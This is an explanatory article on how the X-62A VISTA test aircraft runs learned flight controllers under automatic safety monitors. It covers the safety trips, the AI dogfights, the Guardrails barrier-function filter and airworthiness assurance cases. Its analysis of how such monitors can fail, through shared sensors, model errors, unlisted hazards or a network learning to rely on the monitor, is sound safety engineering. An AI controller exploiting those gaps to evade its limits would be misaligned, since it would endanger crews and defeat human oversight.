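Since December 2022, the US Air Force has been flying learned controllers under an automatic monitor on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16D fighter. The aircraft, also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), first flew in 1992, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* lists only one in existence. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California.

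For most of its life, the aircraft imitated other aircraft. Its simulation system changes how the F-16 responds to the stick, so students can learn to evaluate an unstable or unpredictable design without flying a real one. Some of these imitations are designed to handle badly, so the crew needs a quick, reliable way to end them. The aircraft therefore already had protection against bad control software when it first flew with learned controllers.

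### How experimental software flies the aircraft

A recent upgrade allowed software as well as people to fly these experiments. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) describes the main addition, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which includes a new mission computer and tablet displays in both cockpits.

SACS is the interface between the experimental software and the aircraft. In tests by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), SACS sent measurements of the aircraft's motion to their experimental software, which returned a roll rate and a load factor. The load factor is the pull on the aircraft and crew, measured in g, and is 1 g in level flight. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of software calculated how far to move the elevator,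 ailerons and rudder. The experimental software never moved a control surface directly, so disconnecting it left a complete F-16 control system in place.

#### The safety trips

The X-62A's safety system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. It dates from the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged in the upgrade. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

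Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that the X-62A's simulation system confines experiments to a smaller flight envelope inside the F-16's full one. The gap between the two envelopes gives the pilot room to recover after a test crosses a boundary. This is a simplex architecture in which a person completes the recovery.

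Suppose the airframe can withstand 9 g and engineers set a trip at 7 g. If the trip takes a quarter of a second to work and an agent pulls hard enough to raise the load by 6 g per second, the load peaks at 8.5 g, which the airframe can withstand. At 10 g per second, the load would reach 9.5 g, so engineers would have to set the trip lower, and the agent could use less of the aircraft's performance.

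Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. A safety pilot has to know this, because taking the controls too early could disturb a recovery that is already working.

#### Why every test could be "low risk"

Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every flight test with them had been low risk, meaning that the danger was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". Both can be true if the safety of the flight doesn't depend on the agent. A bad decision by the agent triggers a trip, and the school loses a few minutes of testing.

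Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the school during the first AI dogfights, said in remarks quoted by The Debrief that the aircraft's safety features had allowed the team to take "elevated technical risk", meaning a higher risk that the experiment won't work. On the X-62A, this risk is largely separate from danger to the crew, whereas the two rise together in most flight testing.

Gray's claim holds only if the trips cover every way an agent could endanger the aircraft and the pilot can always finish the recovery. Test conditions can make both more likely. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical X-62A test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would join a crewed aircraft in formation. They assumed daylight, clear weather, no other traffic nearby and a minimum altitude high enough to rule out hitting the ground. In early flights the lead aircraft could be simulated,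 so the agent could not collide with it. Even with these precautions, they described the safety pilot as "the last line of safety".

### The first flights, in December 2022

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights for two programmes between 1 and 16 December 2022. The laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, tested agents that fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tested agents in close-range dogfights, also against simulated opponents.

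EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied an agent for ACE, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase because the X-62A was available, which saved a year or more. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results.

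#### What 17 hours can prove

Lockheed Martin says that an AI agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours during these tests. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* describes flight tests "over a 17-hr. period", but the flights took place over several days, so 17 hours is almost certainly the total flight time. That averages about 85 minutes for each of the 12 flights, which is long enough to suggest that the total may include some time with a pilot in control.

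Taking the full 17 hours and assuming no failures at all, the 3/T rule gives

3/17 ≈ 0.18 failures per hour

as the 95% upper bound. In other words, the flights alone could not rule out one dangerous failure every six hours or so. Even this is generous, because it treats all the agents as one. If five agents had shared the time equally, each would have flown 3.4 hours, and the bound for each would be about 0.9 failures per hour. Researchers also updated some agents between flights, which divides the time further.

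Confidence in the tests' safety therefore had to come from the safety trips, because the agents' flying record was not enough to call the tests low risk. The school had been using the trips for decades with other experimental controllers. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Kohler refers to 30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections. That experience is good evidence that the mechanism works, although the agents may reach some limits more often, or in stranger ways, than earlier experiments did.

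### New agents within hours

During the December tests, engineers could switch agents on the aircraft in minutes. An official from the laboratory's programme said the team could also update an agent with flight data and fly the new version within hours "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". The official credited this to the design of the safety trips.

This seems to conflict with the principle that new flight software creates a new configuration, which needs a new approval. The laboratory's account doesn't describe the approval paperwork, but a likely explanation is that the approval covered the aircraft, the SACS interface, the trips and the flight limits, and treated the agent as a replaceable part that nobody relied on for safety. The test plan might then have permitted any agent loaded through SACS, provided the trips were active and the aircraft stayed within a stated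 altitude band. Under such an approval, replacing version 12 of an agent with version 13 would change nothing that the reviewers had relied on, but moving a trip from 7 g to 8 g would, and so would need a new review.

ACE teams still tested each agent on the ground before it flew, first in a software simulation and then with the real hardware connected, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot. Using this process, one team trained a new type of neural network and flew it within six months.

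The ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of more than 4,700 lines per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). That is a high rate for a fighter, but lines of code are a poor measure of how much a learned controller has changed. Retraining can alter every weight in a network without any change to the code, and even large changes to supporting code may not affect how the agent flies.

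None of this meant that the agents themselves were approved. At an April 2024 briefing, Valpiani said that aircraft controlled by machine learning had no pathway to flight certification (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024).

### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, ACE replaced the simulated opponent with a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first in which AI flew an F-16 against a human-piloted one in close-range combat. A crew remained on board the X-62A. Officials declined to say who won, citing national security.

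The team began with the agent defending, then let it attack, and finally flew the two aircraft at each other nose to nose. Kohler reports that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which was probably their combined speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead describes the aircraft as "flying at Mach 2", which would be unusually fast for a turning fight.

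Accounts also differ on the number of flights. According to Kohler's release, the software changes were made over a total of 21 test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, which would mean there were more than 21 in all. A few extra flights would hardly change the statistical bound, so the difference matters little for safety.

#### How the team enforced the training rules

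Air forces have training rules for practice combat, such as minimum distances and altitudes, to stop pilots from taking wartime risks in peacetime. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the agents' developers, gives two examples. The crews had to break off an engagement (a "knock-it-off") if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

The team built some of the rules into the agents. In early simulations, the agents consistently beat human pilots, but no rule kept them from overloading the airframe. Hefron said the developers added structural limits before live flight. According to Breaking Defense, DARPA's engineers also wrote safety algorithms for the agents and sometimes revised the flight software within a day.

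Other rules came from pilots' experience. On early flights, pilots told Shield AI that its agent closed too aggressively on the opponent when lining up a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to the distance remaining. Engineers added this constraint to training, and Shield AI says later flights were immediately safer and more precise. Closing aggressively had probably looked like good tactics in simulation, where the opponent can't be injured.

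Distance from another aircraft is harder to protect than g or altitude. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. That leaves a safety pilot almost no time to react, so the crew has to judge well beforehand whether the aircraft will pass at a safe distance. The same problem arose in Have Raider, a 2015 test on this aircraft in which a conventional controller joined a formation. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues note that an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft was on board but only recorded when it would have acted, so the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision.

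#### How often people or trips intervened

The public record of interventions is encouraging but incomplete. Hefron said the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the flights before the dogfights. Kohler says the test pilots didn't have to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Valpiani said the agents broke no training rules.

These statements all concern decisions by pilots or violations of the rules. An automatic safety trip can disengage an agent before a pilot sees any need to act and before the agent has broken a rule. The official accounts of the ACE flights do not give the number of trips, and are equally consistent with none or with thirty. The number matters for a future aircraft. Thirty trips would show that the flights tested the monitor repeatedly and that the agents often needed it. If there were none, the agents would look better, but the flights would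 provide almost no evidence about whether the monitor could stop a bad one.

The organisations making these statements also ran the programme or supplied its software. They are best placed to know, but they have released no data that an outsider could check.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while an AI agent flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft flew at more than 550 miles per hour. The flight showed the Air Force's confidence in the arrangement, but one more uneventful flight added very little evidence about its safety.

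### Missile evasion and live sensors

In a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin throughout 2025 to train and test the next agents, which had to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that at least five agents reached the final stage of about six live flights that autumn.

To keep the agents from exploiting errors in a single simulator, the developers trained them in many simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, a method called domain randomisation. If the lift at steep angles varies between simulations, for example, an agent that relies on too much lift will fail in some of them, and training will discourage that reliance. Randomisation does not protect against an error that all the simulations share, so the developers then moved the best agents to more accurate simulators and finally to the aircraft.

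A crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. The crew then took over the controls. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin counted more than 100 test points, but neither account gives the number of runs that ended because the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters.

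Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to the fighter pilots, but some were not. First Lieutenant James Wang recalled that one agent, to turn left, banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling. The crew floated out of their seats under negative g before the aircraft dived. A monitor can handle an unfamiliar manoeuvre like this more easily than a reviewer can, because it doesn't have to recognise the manoeuvre, only check the load factor against a lower and an upper limit.

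Lockheed Martin said the project proved agents could be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time". The flights support the claims about monitoring and control better than the claim about understanding. The team tested algorithms that compare an agent's real flying with its simulated performance. Engineers could use these to detect that an agent was behaving differently in the air, but not necessarily to learn why.

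#### The 2026 upgrade

Until recently, the X-62A's agents fought with clean data. In 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed the lack of real sensors and of uncooperative opponents among the aircraft's limitations. The HAVE HEAT programme addressed part of this problem in April 2026. An agent used an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 jet and flew the X-62A to intercept it, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

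In the earlier dogfights, people had locked on to the target while the AI flew. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites a spokesman at Edwards who said the AI now locked on by itself. This adds a new risk, because an agent can fly exactly as its developers intended and still head for the wrong place if its sensor data is wrong. A trip based on the X-62A's own g or altitude would still work. Collision protection is less certain if it depends on the same faulty estimate of the other aircraft's position.

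A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested enhanced safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no figures for how often the rules intervened. Engineers are now installing a radar and expect to finish it and limited flight tests by the end of 2026. Fuller testing should resume in early 2027.

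### Guardrails, a filter in flight

A safety trip ends the experiment, which is a drawback when the agent has to work close to a limit. Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler method, a safety filter called Guardrails, on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. Guardrails mixes the operator's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. To their knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The operator in every test was a human pilot, not an AI agent.

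#### The backup turn

The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Level flight keeps the aircraft above a floor and below a ceiling, and turning round takes it away from a geofence, a boundary around the permitted airspace. Guardrails turns the aircraft left or right, whichever way is shorter.

In a steady level turn, the bank angle φ fixes both the load factor n and the radius R:

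n = 1/cos φ and R = V²/(g tan φ)

At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the load factor is 2 g, the radius is about 2,350 m and the turn takes 37 seconds. At 75 degrees, the radius falls to about 1,090 m and the time to 17 seconds, but the load factor rises to 3.9 g. A steeper turn therefore lets Guardrails intervene later, up to the load the aircraft and crew can tolerate.

Guardrails repeatedly predicts this turn from the aircraft's current position and speed, and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. If the aircraft is descending 900 feet above the floor and would be 300 feet above it at the lowest point of the turn, h is 300 feet. When there are several limits, h is the smallest margin to any of them. Guardrails also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn before the prediction ends.

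#### The blending formula

A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much control the backup has:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e<sup>−β max(0, h)</sup>

The constant β determines how close to the limit the backup begins to take over. With a large margin, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Because the backup can keep the aircraft safe from there, the aircraft never leaves the safe set, provided the prediction model is correct.

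Suppose β is 0.005 per foot. The pilot pushes the nose down towards the floor, requesting 0.5 g, while the backup requests 2 g.

| Margin h | Backup's share λ | Blended load factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 0.01 | 0.51 g |
| 500 ft | 0.08 | 0.62 g |
| 200 ft | 0.37 | 1.05 g |
| 100 ft | 0.61 | 1.41 g |
| 0 | 1 | 2 g |

At 500 feet the pilot would notice little difference. By 200 feet the blended command is slightly above 1 g, so the descent starts to level off even though the pilot is still pushing.

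Guardrails predicts one manoeuvre and takes a weighted average, which is simpler than solving an optimisation problem at each step, as an ordinary barrier-function filter does. But the average isn't necessarily the smallest change that would keep the aircraft safe, so Guardrails may correct the pilot more than it needs to.

#### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. The pilots deliberately flew at each limit separately, then at combinations of limits.

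In the load-factor test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to request far more than 4 g. Guardrails capped the command at 4 g without any blending.

The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Starting just below 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. The pilot kept some control because λ never reached 1, and λ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit.

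The geofence was a harder test because Guardrails had to coordinate roll and pitch. The pilot flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll back towards the boundary, but Guardrails had nearly full control and allowed very little roll in that direction. In one of the final tests, which combined all the limits, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees at the geofence. When the pilot flew at the geofence again and reached the floor at the same time, Guardrails let the aircraft pull up but held the commanded load to 4 g. Another combined test lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to cross the limits.

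#### Overshoots, oscillations and a simple model

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the measured load factor went past its limits by fractions of a g in several tests. They had limited the command, not the load itself. Their model assumes that the load approaches the commanded value smoothly and never passes it:

dn/dt = (n<sub>command</sub> − n)/τ

where τ is a time constant. If n starts below 4 g and the command never exceeds 4 g, n can't exceed 4 g either. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way, so its load rose briefly past the command. The overshoots did no harm here, because 4 g is well within what an F-16 can take. With a limit set at the structure's true strength, the same error could damage the aircraft. Engineers could fix it by setting the command limit slightly lower or by using a better model.

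Near the floor, the aircraft also bounced gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing. The example in the table shows how this can happen. If both requests stay constant, the blended command equals 1 g when λ is one third, which occurs at a margin of about 220 feet. The aircraft pulls up below that margin, as the backup's share grows, and descends again above it, as the pilot's share grows. Because the aircraft takes time to respond, it overshoots in both directions.

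Handing control to the backup more abruptly would reduce the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues chose not to because they wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limit. An AI agent wouldn't need that authority, but it might react to the bouncing in ways a person would not, especially if it was trained without a filter that altered its commands.

The model also simplified the aircraft to a point, assumed no wind, and assumed that the nose always pointed along the flight path. The guardrails didn't control airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. This gap is more serious than the g overshoots, because a slow aircraft has less lift available and may not be able to fly the backup turn that the prediction assumes. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle to the airflow.

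Even if all 14 test points count as successes, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% per test, at 95% confidence. Singletary also has a commercial interest in the method, as chief executive of a company that develops safety software for robots. The flights are still valuable evidence because the pilots were trying to make the system fail, which made the tests much more informative than 14 ordinary manoeuvres would have been.

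The most important missing test would put a learned controller in place of the pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a neural network on a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation. A pilot pushes against a limit a few times in a flight and stops when something feels wrong, while a learned controller might push against it for the whole fight, changing its commands rapidly in ways that the simple model predicts poorly.

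### What a pilot still had to do

Engineers could use much of this arrangement on other aircraft. They can put untrusted software behind a narrow interface, confine it to part of the flight envelope and let an older, well-tested system disconnect it. They would have to work out the limits and reaction times again for each airframe, but they wouldn't have to understand every agent that flew on it. The X-62A flights are good evidence that this can work with agents that change from day to day.

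The recovery is harder to copy, because the X-62A's automatic system only had to stabilise the aircraft until a pilot could take over. The pilot then checked for other traffic, decided whether to continue the test, and flew home and landed. In one of the Guardrails tests, a pilot took over while the filter was still active, which ended the run. On an aircraft with nobody on board, verified software or a remote operator would have to do everything the pilot did, even if the radio link or a sensor had also failed.

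## Building an airworthiness case on a monitor

Approval of an aircraft with nobody on board has to depend on the monitor instead of a safety pilot. The programme office must explain why the monitor makes the aircraft safe even though nobody has verified the software that flies it. MIL-HDBK-516C does not provide this explanation, so the chief engineer has to write one that the technical airworthiness authority will accept.

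### How a monitor changes what engineers verify

Rowanhill and colleagues write the usual reasoning behind a certification basis as a short formula:

C and V, therefore P

C stands for the properties that engineers have verified in the controller, V for those they have verified in the vehicle, and P for the safety properties that the authority wants, such as never hitting another aircraft. With a monitor, the formula becomes

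C′ and R and V′, therefore P

R stands for the verified properties of the monitor. C′ and V′ are simpler sets of properties for the controller and the vehicle.

For ground avoidance, C would include the property that the controller never dives too low, which nobody can show for a large neural network. C′ might require only that the network sends its commands in the right format, on time and through the monitor. R would include the property that the monitor never accepts a command that makes recovery impossible. V′ would cover how quickly the aircraft rolls level and pulls up, but not how it behaves in every dogfight manoeuvre.

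The "therefore" is inductive, so the verified properties make the conclusion very likely but not certain. Rowanhill and colleagues claim only that the new properties might be easier to verify. If a hazard is hard to measure, a monitor for it could be as difficult to verify as the controller.

The new reasoning is also hard to present in a compliance report. The handbook's criteria are based on the first formula, so there is no obvious place for evidence such as measurements of the monitor's switching delay. Without an explanation of how the results relate to each other, reviewers would receive many detailed results and have to trust that together they show the aircraft is safe.

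### The Air Force advisory on complex functions

The Air Force has acknowledged the problem but not settled it. Its position appears in *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (AA-22-02), a short advisory dated 26 October 2022. Jacqueline Janning-Lask signed it as technical airworthiness authority. It applies to every Air Force aircraft and every edition of MIL-HDBK-516, and deals mainly with the handbook's section 15, on computer systems and software.

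The advisory uses "complex functions" to mean software that uses learning or adaptive algorithms instead of pre-programmed behaviour. The U.S. Air Force says such designs typically do not meet all of section 15's verification expectations, but the advisory does not specify an acceptable substitute. It says programme offices "may have to develop specific architectures" and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance, and should consult the service's airworthiness engineers early in development.

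A monitor could count as a specific architecture, but the advisory doesn't mention monitors or run-time assurance. It also gives no reliability target or example of a tailored standard. Each programme therefore has to negotiate its own substitute for the usual software evidence.

The Air Force was more specific about another new technology, multicore processors. Its advisory on them, AA-22-02, included draft verification standards for chief engineers to work from (U.S. Air Force, 2022). Dayton Aerospace still listed the advisory among the service's current airworthiness documents in February 2026.

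The advisory groups neural networks with non-deterministic algorithms. A notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2024), which covers propulsion, flight management and flight control, describes AI as "inherently non-deterministic". Neither description is right for a frozen network. But the advisory also warns that ordinary testing and analysis may not be enough to verify these designs, and that applies to frozen networks too. The British notice took effect immediately as interim guidance, with specific assurance standards to follow.

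In civil aviation, a project sponsored by the FAA is studying the Overarching Properties as a more general alternative means of compliance for software that uses machine learning. The three properties are that the stated behaviour is what the aircraft needs, the software behaves as stated, and anything else it does is harmless. An applicant has to argue that a system has these properties rather than complete a fixed list of activities.

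### The structure of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system has a stated safety property. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence such as a proof or a test report at the end of each branch. British regulators have long used such cases for nuclear plants and military aircraft. A case in this format can still contain errors, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did.

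Rowanhill and colleagues built an assurance case for a neural network whose commands pass through a safety filter. They kept the handbook's own methods wherever those were practical, and used the argument only for criteria 14.3.3 and 15.2.3. In outline, it runs as follows:

- Main claim: the network and filter together keep the aircraft within its safety limits, even when the network gives an unsafe command.
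  - Simulations of representative and extreme situations show that the system works as intended. This supports the claim but cannot establish it.
  - Every command passes through the filter, and the filter sends out only commands that respect the limits.
    - A known algorithm can find such a command reliably and in time.
    - Engineers have derived a correct control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin, for each limit.
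    - The filter can satisfy all the barrier functions together.
  - The design requirements eliminate faults in the software and hardware that do this.

The main claim applies only if the aircraft carries out the filter's commands correctly and the system stays in control without interruption. The argument therefore does not cover a jammed elevator, which other parts of the compliance report must address.

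| Criterion in MIL-HDBK-516C | What it requires | What the argument adds | Limit stated by Rowanhill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | Evaluation of the software to eliminate its contribution to hazards | The control function does not cause the hazards that the filter prevents | Covers only those hazards |
| 15.2.3 | A plan to verify all the system's functions | The filter provides an indirect way to verify the control function | None |

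If a filter only prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence, the argument for 14.3.3 provides no evidence that the network won't stall the aircraft. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore describe the criterion as partially satisfied.

"None" seems too generous for 15.2.3. The filter argument verifies that the aircraft respects its limits, but the control function also has to perform useful tasks, such as flying a straight approach to the runway. A plan to verify all the functions would also need tests of those tasks.

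#### The evidence it demands

Rowanhill and colleagues say the argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories in their table add up to 55. The largest category, proofs and other mathematics, has 11 items. Another 16 items concern requirements, assumptions and simulation inputs, while only five are simulation results.

To support a single barrier function, engineers would first write down the safety limit, have colleagues review it and obtain the authority's signature. They would need a model of how the aircraft moves and a table of the worst gusts it might meet, and would check both against more accurate simulations, published data or expert opinion. They would also document the update rate and delay of each measurement, derive the barrier function, and test it in extreme and abnormal conditions.

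Most of this effort goes into checking models and assumptions, which is sensible because the filter's mathematics is only as reliable as they are. Flight testing is not among the categories, though the handbook's ordinary methods would add some. For a fighter, an authority should also want to see many deliberate recoveries in real flight.

The work is a demonstration on an abstract system, so it did not require evidence for a particular aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped fund it, but it is not official guidance.

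According to lesliehenry1, Revision D of the handbook has dropped the separate criterion statements, so a new contract could not simply reuse an argument written against 14.3.3 and 15.2.3. Dayton Aerospace had also expected the revision to remove most process requirements, so the requirement for a verification plan in 15.2.3 is probably more likely to have changed than the requirement in 14.3.3 that software should not contribute to hazards.

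### Six premises and their weaknesses

A switching monitor would need a different tree of claims, but a case built on any monitor depends on much the same premises:

1. Engineers can write each hazard as a limit on something the aircraft can measure.
2. The monitor receives the aircraft's true state in time.
3. The monitor's model predicts the aircraft's motion accurately enough.
4. A recovery exists from every state the monitor permits.
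5. The aircraft can respect all its limits at the same time.
6. The monitor is independent of the learned controller, and engineers have verified it to the required level.

Therefore, the learned controller cannot cause any of these hazards, whatever it commands.

The argument needs all six, so strong evidence for one doesn't compensate for a failure in another.

#### Turning hazards into limits

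A monitor can easily compare altitude and load factor with a limit, but it has more trouble with the turbulent wake behind another jet because ordinary aircraft sensors don't show where the wake is. The list of hazards may also be incomplete, and a monitor offers no protection against a hazard that nobody thought of.

When a hazard can't be measured directly, engineers can often set a cautious limit on something measurable instead, such as distance from the path another jet has just flown. A systematic analysis makes it less likely that the list of hazards will have omissions. The list needs to cover only the dangers that the learned controller's commands could cause. Engineers can deal with others, such as engine fires and fuel leaks, by ordinary means.

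#### Getting the true state in time

Known errors and delays cost space but need not cost safety. Suppose two aircraft must stay 150 m apart. If the measured distance could be wrong by 10 m, and the data are 0.2 seconds old while the aircraft close at 100 m/s, the monitor should treat 180 m as the limit:

150 + 10 + (0.2 × 100) = 180 m

Errors of unknown size are more dangerous, especially because the learned controller and the monitor often share sensors. The input manager in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) checks for such errors by comparing independent measurements.

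When a check fails, the monitor's data can't be trusted, but the monitor still has to act. The backup controller should therefore need fewer sensors than normal flight does. A gentle climb with the wings level, for instance, requires attitude and airspeed but not the aircraft's exact position.

#### Predicting the aircraft's motion

A learned controller may learn to fly at the steep angles and low speeds where aircraft models are least accurate. The monitor can tolerate some of this inaccuracy because it only has to predict the recovery, which is much simpler than the fight.

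Even so, a modest error in load factor can add a lot to the height needed for recovery. In the 60-degree dive at 250 m/s calculated earlier, a 5 g pull-up used about 796 m. If the aircraft delivers only 4.5 g, or 10% less, it uses about 910 m, which is 114 m more. A buffer can cover this, but only if flight tests have shown how large the error might be at the speeds and angles the aircraft will use.

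#### A recovery from every permitted state

The filter's guarantee applies only to an aircraft that starts inside the safe set. In their hazard analysis of formation flight, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues considered a crew that switches the monitor off, then back on when the aircraft is already too close to another. They recommended that the cockpit interface check for this and warn the crew before they reactivate the monitor.

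Other aircraft can also make a recovery impossible. A distance that is safe behind a leader turning at 2 g may be too short if the leader turns at 5 g. Engineers can calculate a safe distance only by assuming how hard the other aircraft might manoeuvre. That assumption has to appear in the assurance case and in the aircraft's operating limits.

After a recovery, a pilot or software must still fly the aircraft home. ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, as the safety pilot does on the X-62A. If there is no crew, the assurance case also needs evidence for the software that does this.

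#### Respecting every limit at once

Limits that are harmless separately can be impossible to respect together. For example, an aircraft might be flying at 200 m/s down a corridor of permitted airspace that is 4,000 m wide and closed at the far end. A level turn at 2 g has a radius of about 2,350 m at that speed, so the aircraft needs a width of about 4,700 m to turn round.

The aircraft can follow the side boundaries at any load limit. It could turn back from the end at 2 g if the corridor had no sides, and it could turn back within the corridor at 3.9 g, since that turn needs about 2,180 m. But with a 2 g limit, no level turn at this speed keeps the aircraft inside the corridor. Engineers would miss this conflict if they checked the limits separately or in pairs.

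The solution is to calculate the safe set for all the limits together, which in this case would keep the aircraft from entering the corridor too fast. This is why Rowanhill and colleagues require mathematical evidence that the filter can satisfy all its barrier functions at once. However, each added limit can shrink the safe set and leave the learned controller less freedom to act.

#### Independence and verification

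Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command once every ten hours, and the monitor fails to stop one in 100,000 of them. If the failures are independent, a crash occurs about once every million hours. But if a sensor fault that occurs once every 10,000 hours both makes the controller command a dive and hides the dive from the monitor, a crash occurs about once every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

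Putting the monitor on a separate computer would not fix this. The two components might still share sensors, a power supply, a clock or a model of the aircraft. A shared model is easy to overlook. If a team uses the same simulator to train the network and design the monitor, an error in the simulator's lift data could lead the network to fly at an angle where the monitor's recovery prediction is also wrong. Training the network with the monitor switched on adds another risk, because the network may learn to rely on the monitor.

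Engineers can reduce these dependencies by using different sensors and separate aircraft models, and by checking the monitor's predictions against flight data that the training team never used. They can verify the monitor's software under DO-178C or by another conventional method, normally at the most demanding level if the monitor prevents catastrophic crashes. A small switching monitor could probably reach that level. A filter would be harder to verify because engineers must also show that its optimisation always finishes in time.

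### Close formation flight

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues carried out the most detailed public test of these premises when they analyzed Have Leash, their hypothetical formation test. They used systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson for finding accidents that can happen even when no component has broken.

The analysts first listed the losses they wanted to avoid, including deaths, damage to the aircraft and a failed mission. They then identified six hazards that could lead to those losses and drew a diagram of every person and component that sends commands or information. For each of these signals, they asked what would happen if it were wrong for the situation, missing, too early or late, or applied for too long or too short a time. Where the result would be dangerous, they identified possible causes and then wrote a requirement.

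One possible cause is a mismatch of units. If the filter sends a speed in feet per second to software that expects knots, the aircraft's target speed will be about 69% too high. Engineers who tested each program separately might well miss the error, because both could be working as their developers intended.

Have Leash supplements the usual safety trips and safety pilot with a filter that prevents collisions and enforces a geofence. This arrangement has gaps that would matter more without the safety pilot.

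#### The leader's wake

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues treat jet wash as outside the filter's scope. They note that the filter could steer the aircraft into the leader's wake, where it might lose control, and they make the safety pilot responsible for watching for this. The network would learn in training to stay at least 50 feet from the leader's path over the previous 60 seconds, but nothing on the aircraft would enforce this rule. An uncrewed aircraft would have no safety pilot, so its only protection would be the network's training, which nobody has verified.

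A developer could make the 50-foot rule a hard limit. But Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification of real jet wash, so engineers would need flight data to set a better distance. They would also have to rank the rule below collision avoidance, because crossing the wake could be the only way to avoid hitting the leader, and a quick crossing may be harmless, depending on the aircraft.

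#### The leader's position

The wingman depends on position reports from the leader. A report might be wrong, late or missing, or combine a new position with an old velocity. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues require both aircraft to check whether each value is reasonable, and the wingman to follow a contingency plan if it no longer knows where the leader is. The options include holding its present path, circling, flying to a distant point, or returning to base. They acknowledge that writing these plans is a substantial task in itself.

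There may be little time to carry one out. If the leader accelerates at 20 m/s² towards a wingman 30 m away, it closes the gap in about 1.7 seconds. Have Leash avoids this because its leader flies a planned manoeuvre with limited deviations. That is reasonable for a flight test but not for a leader who comes under attack.

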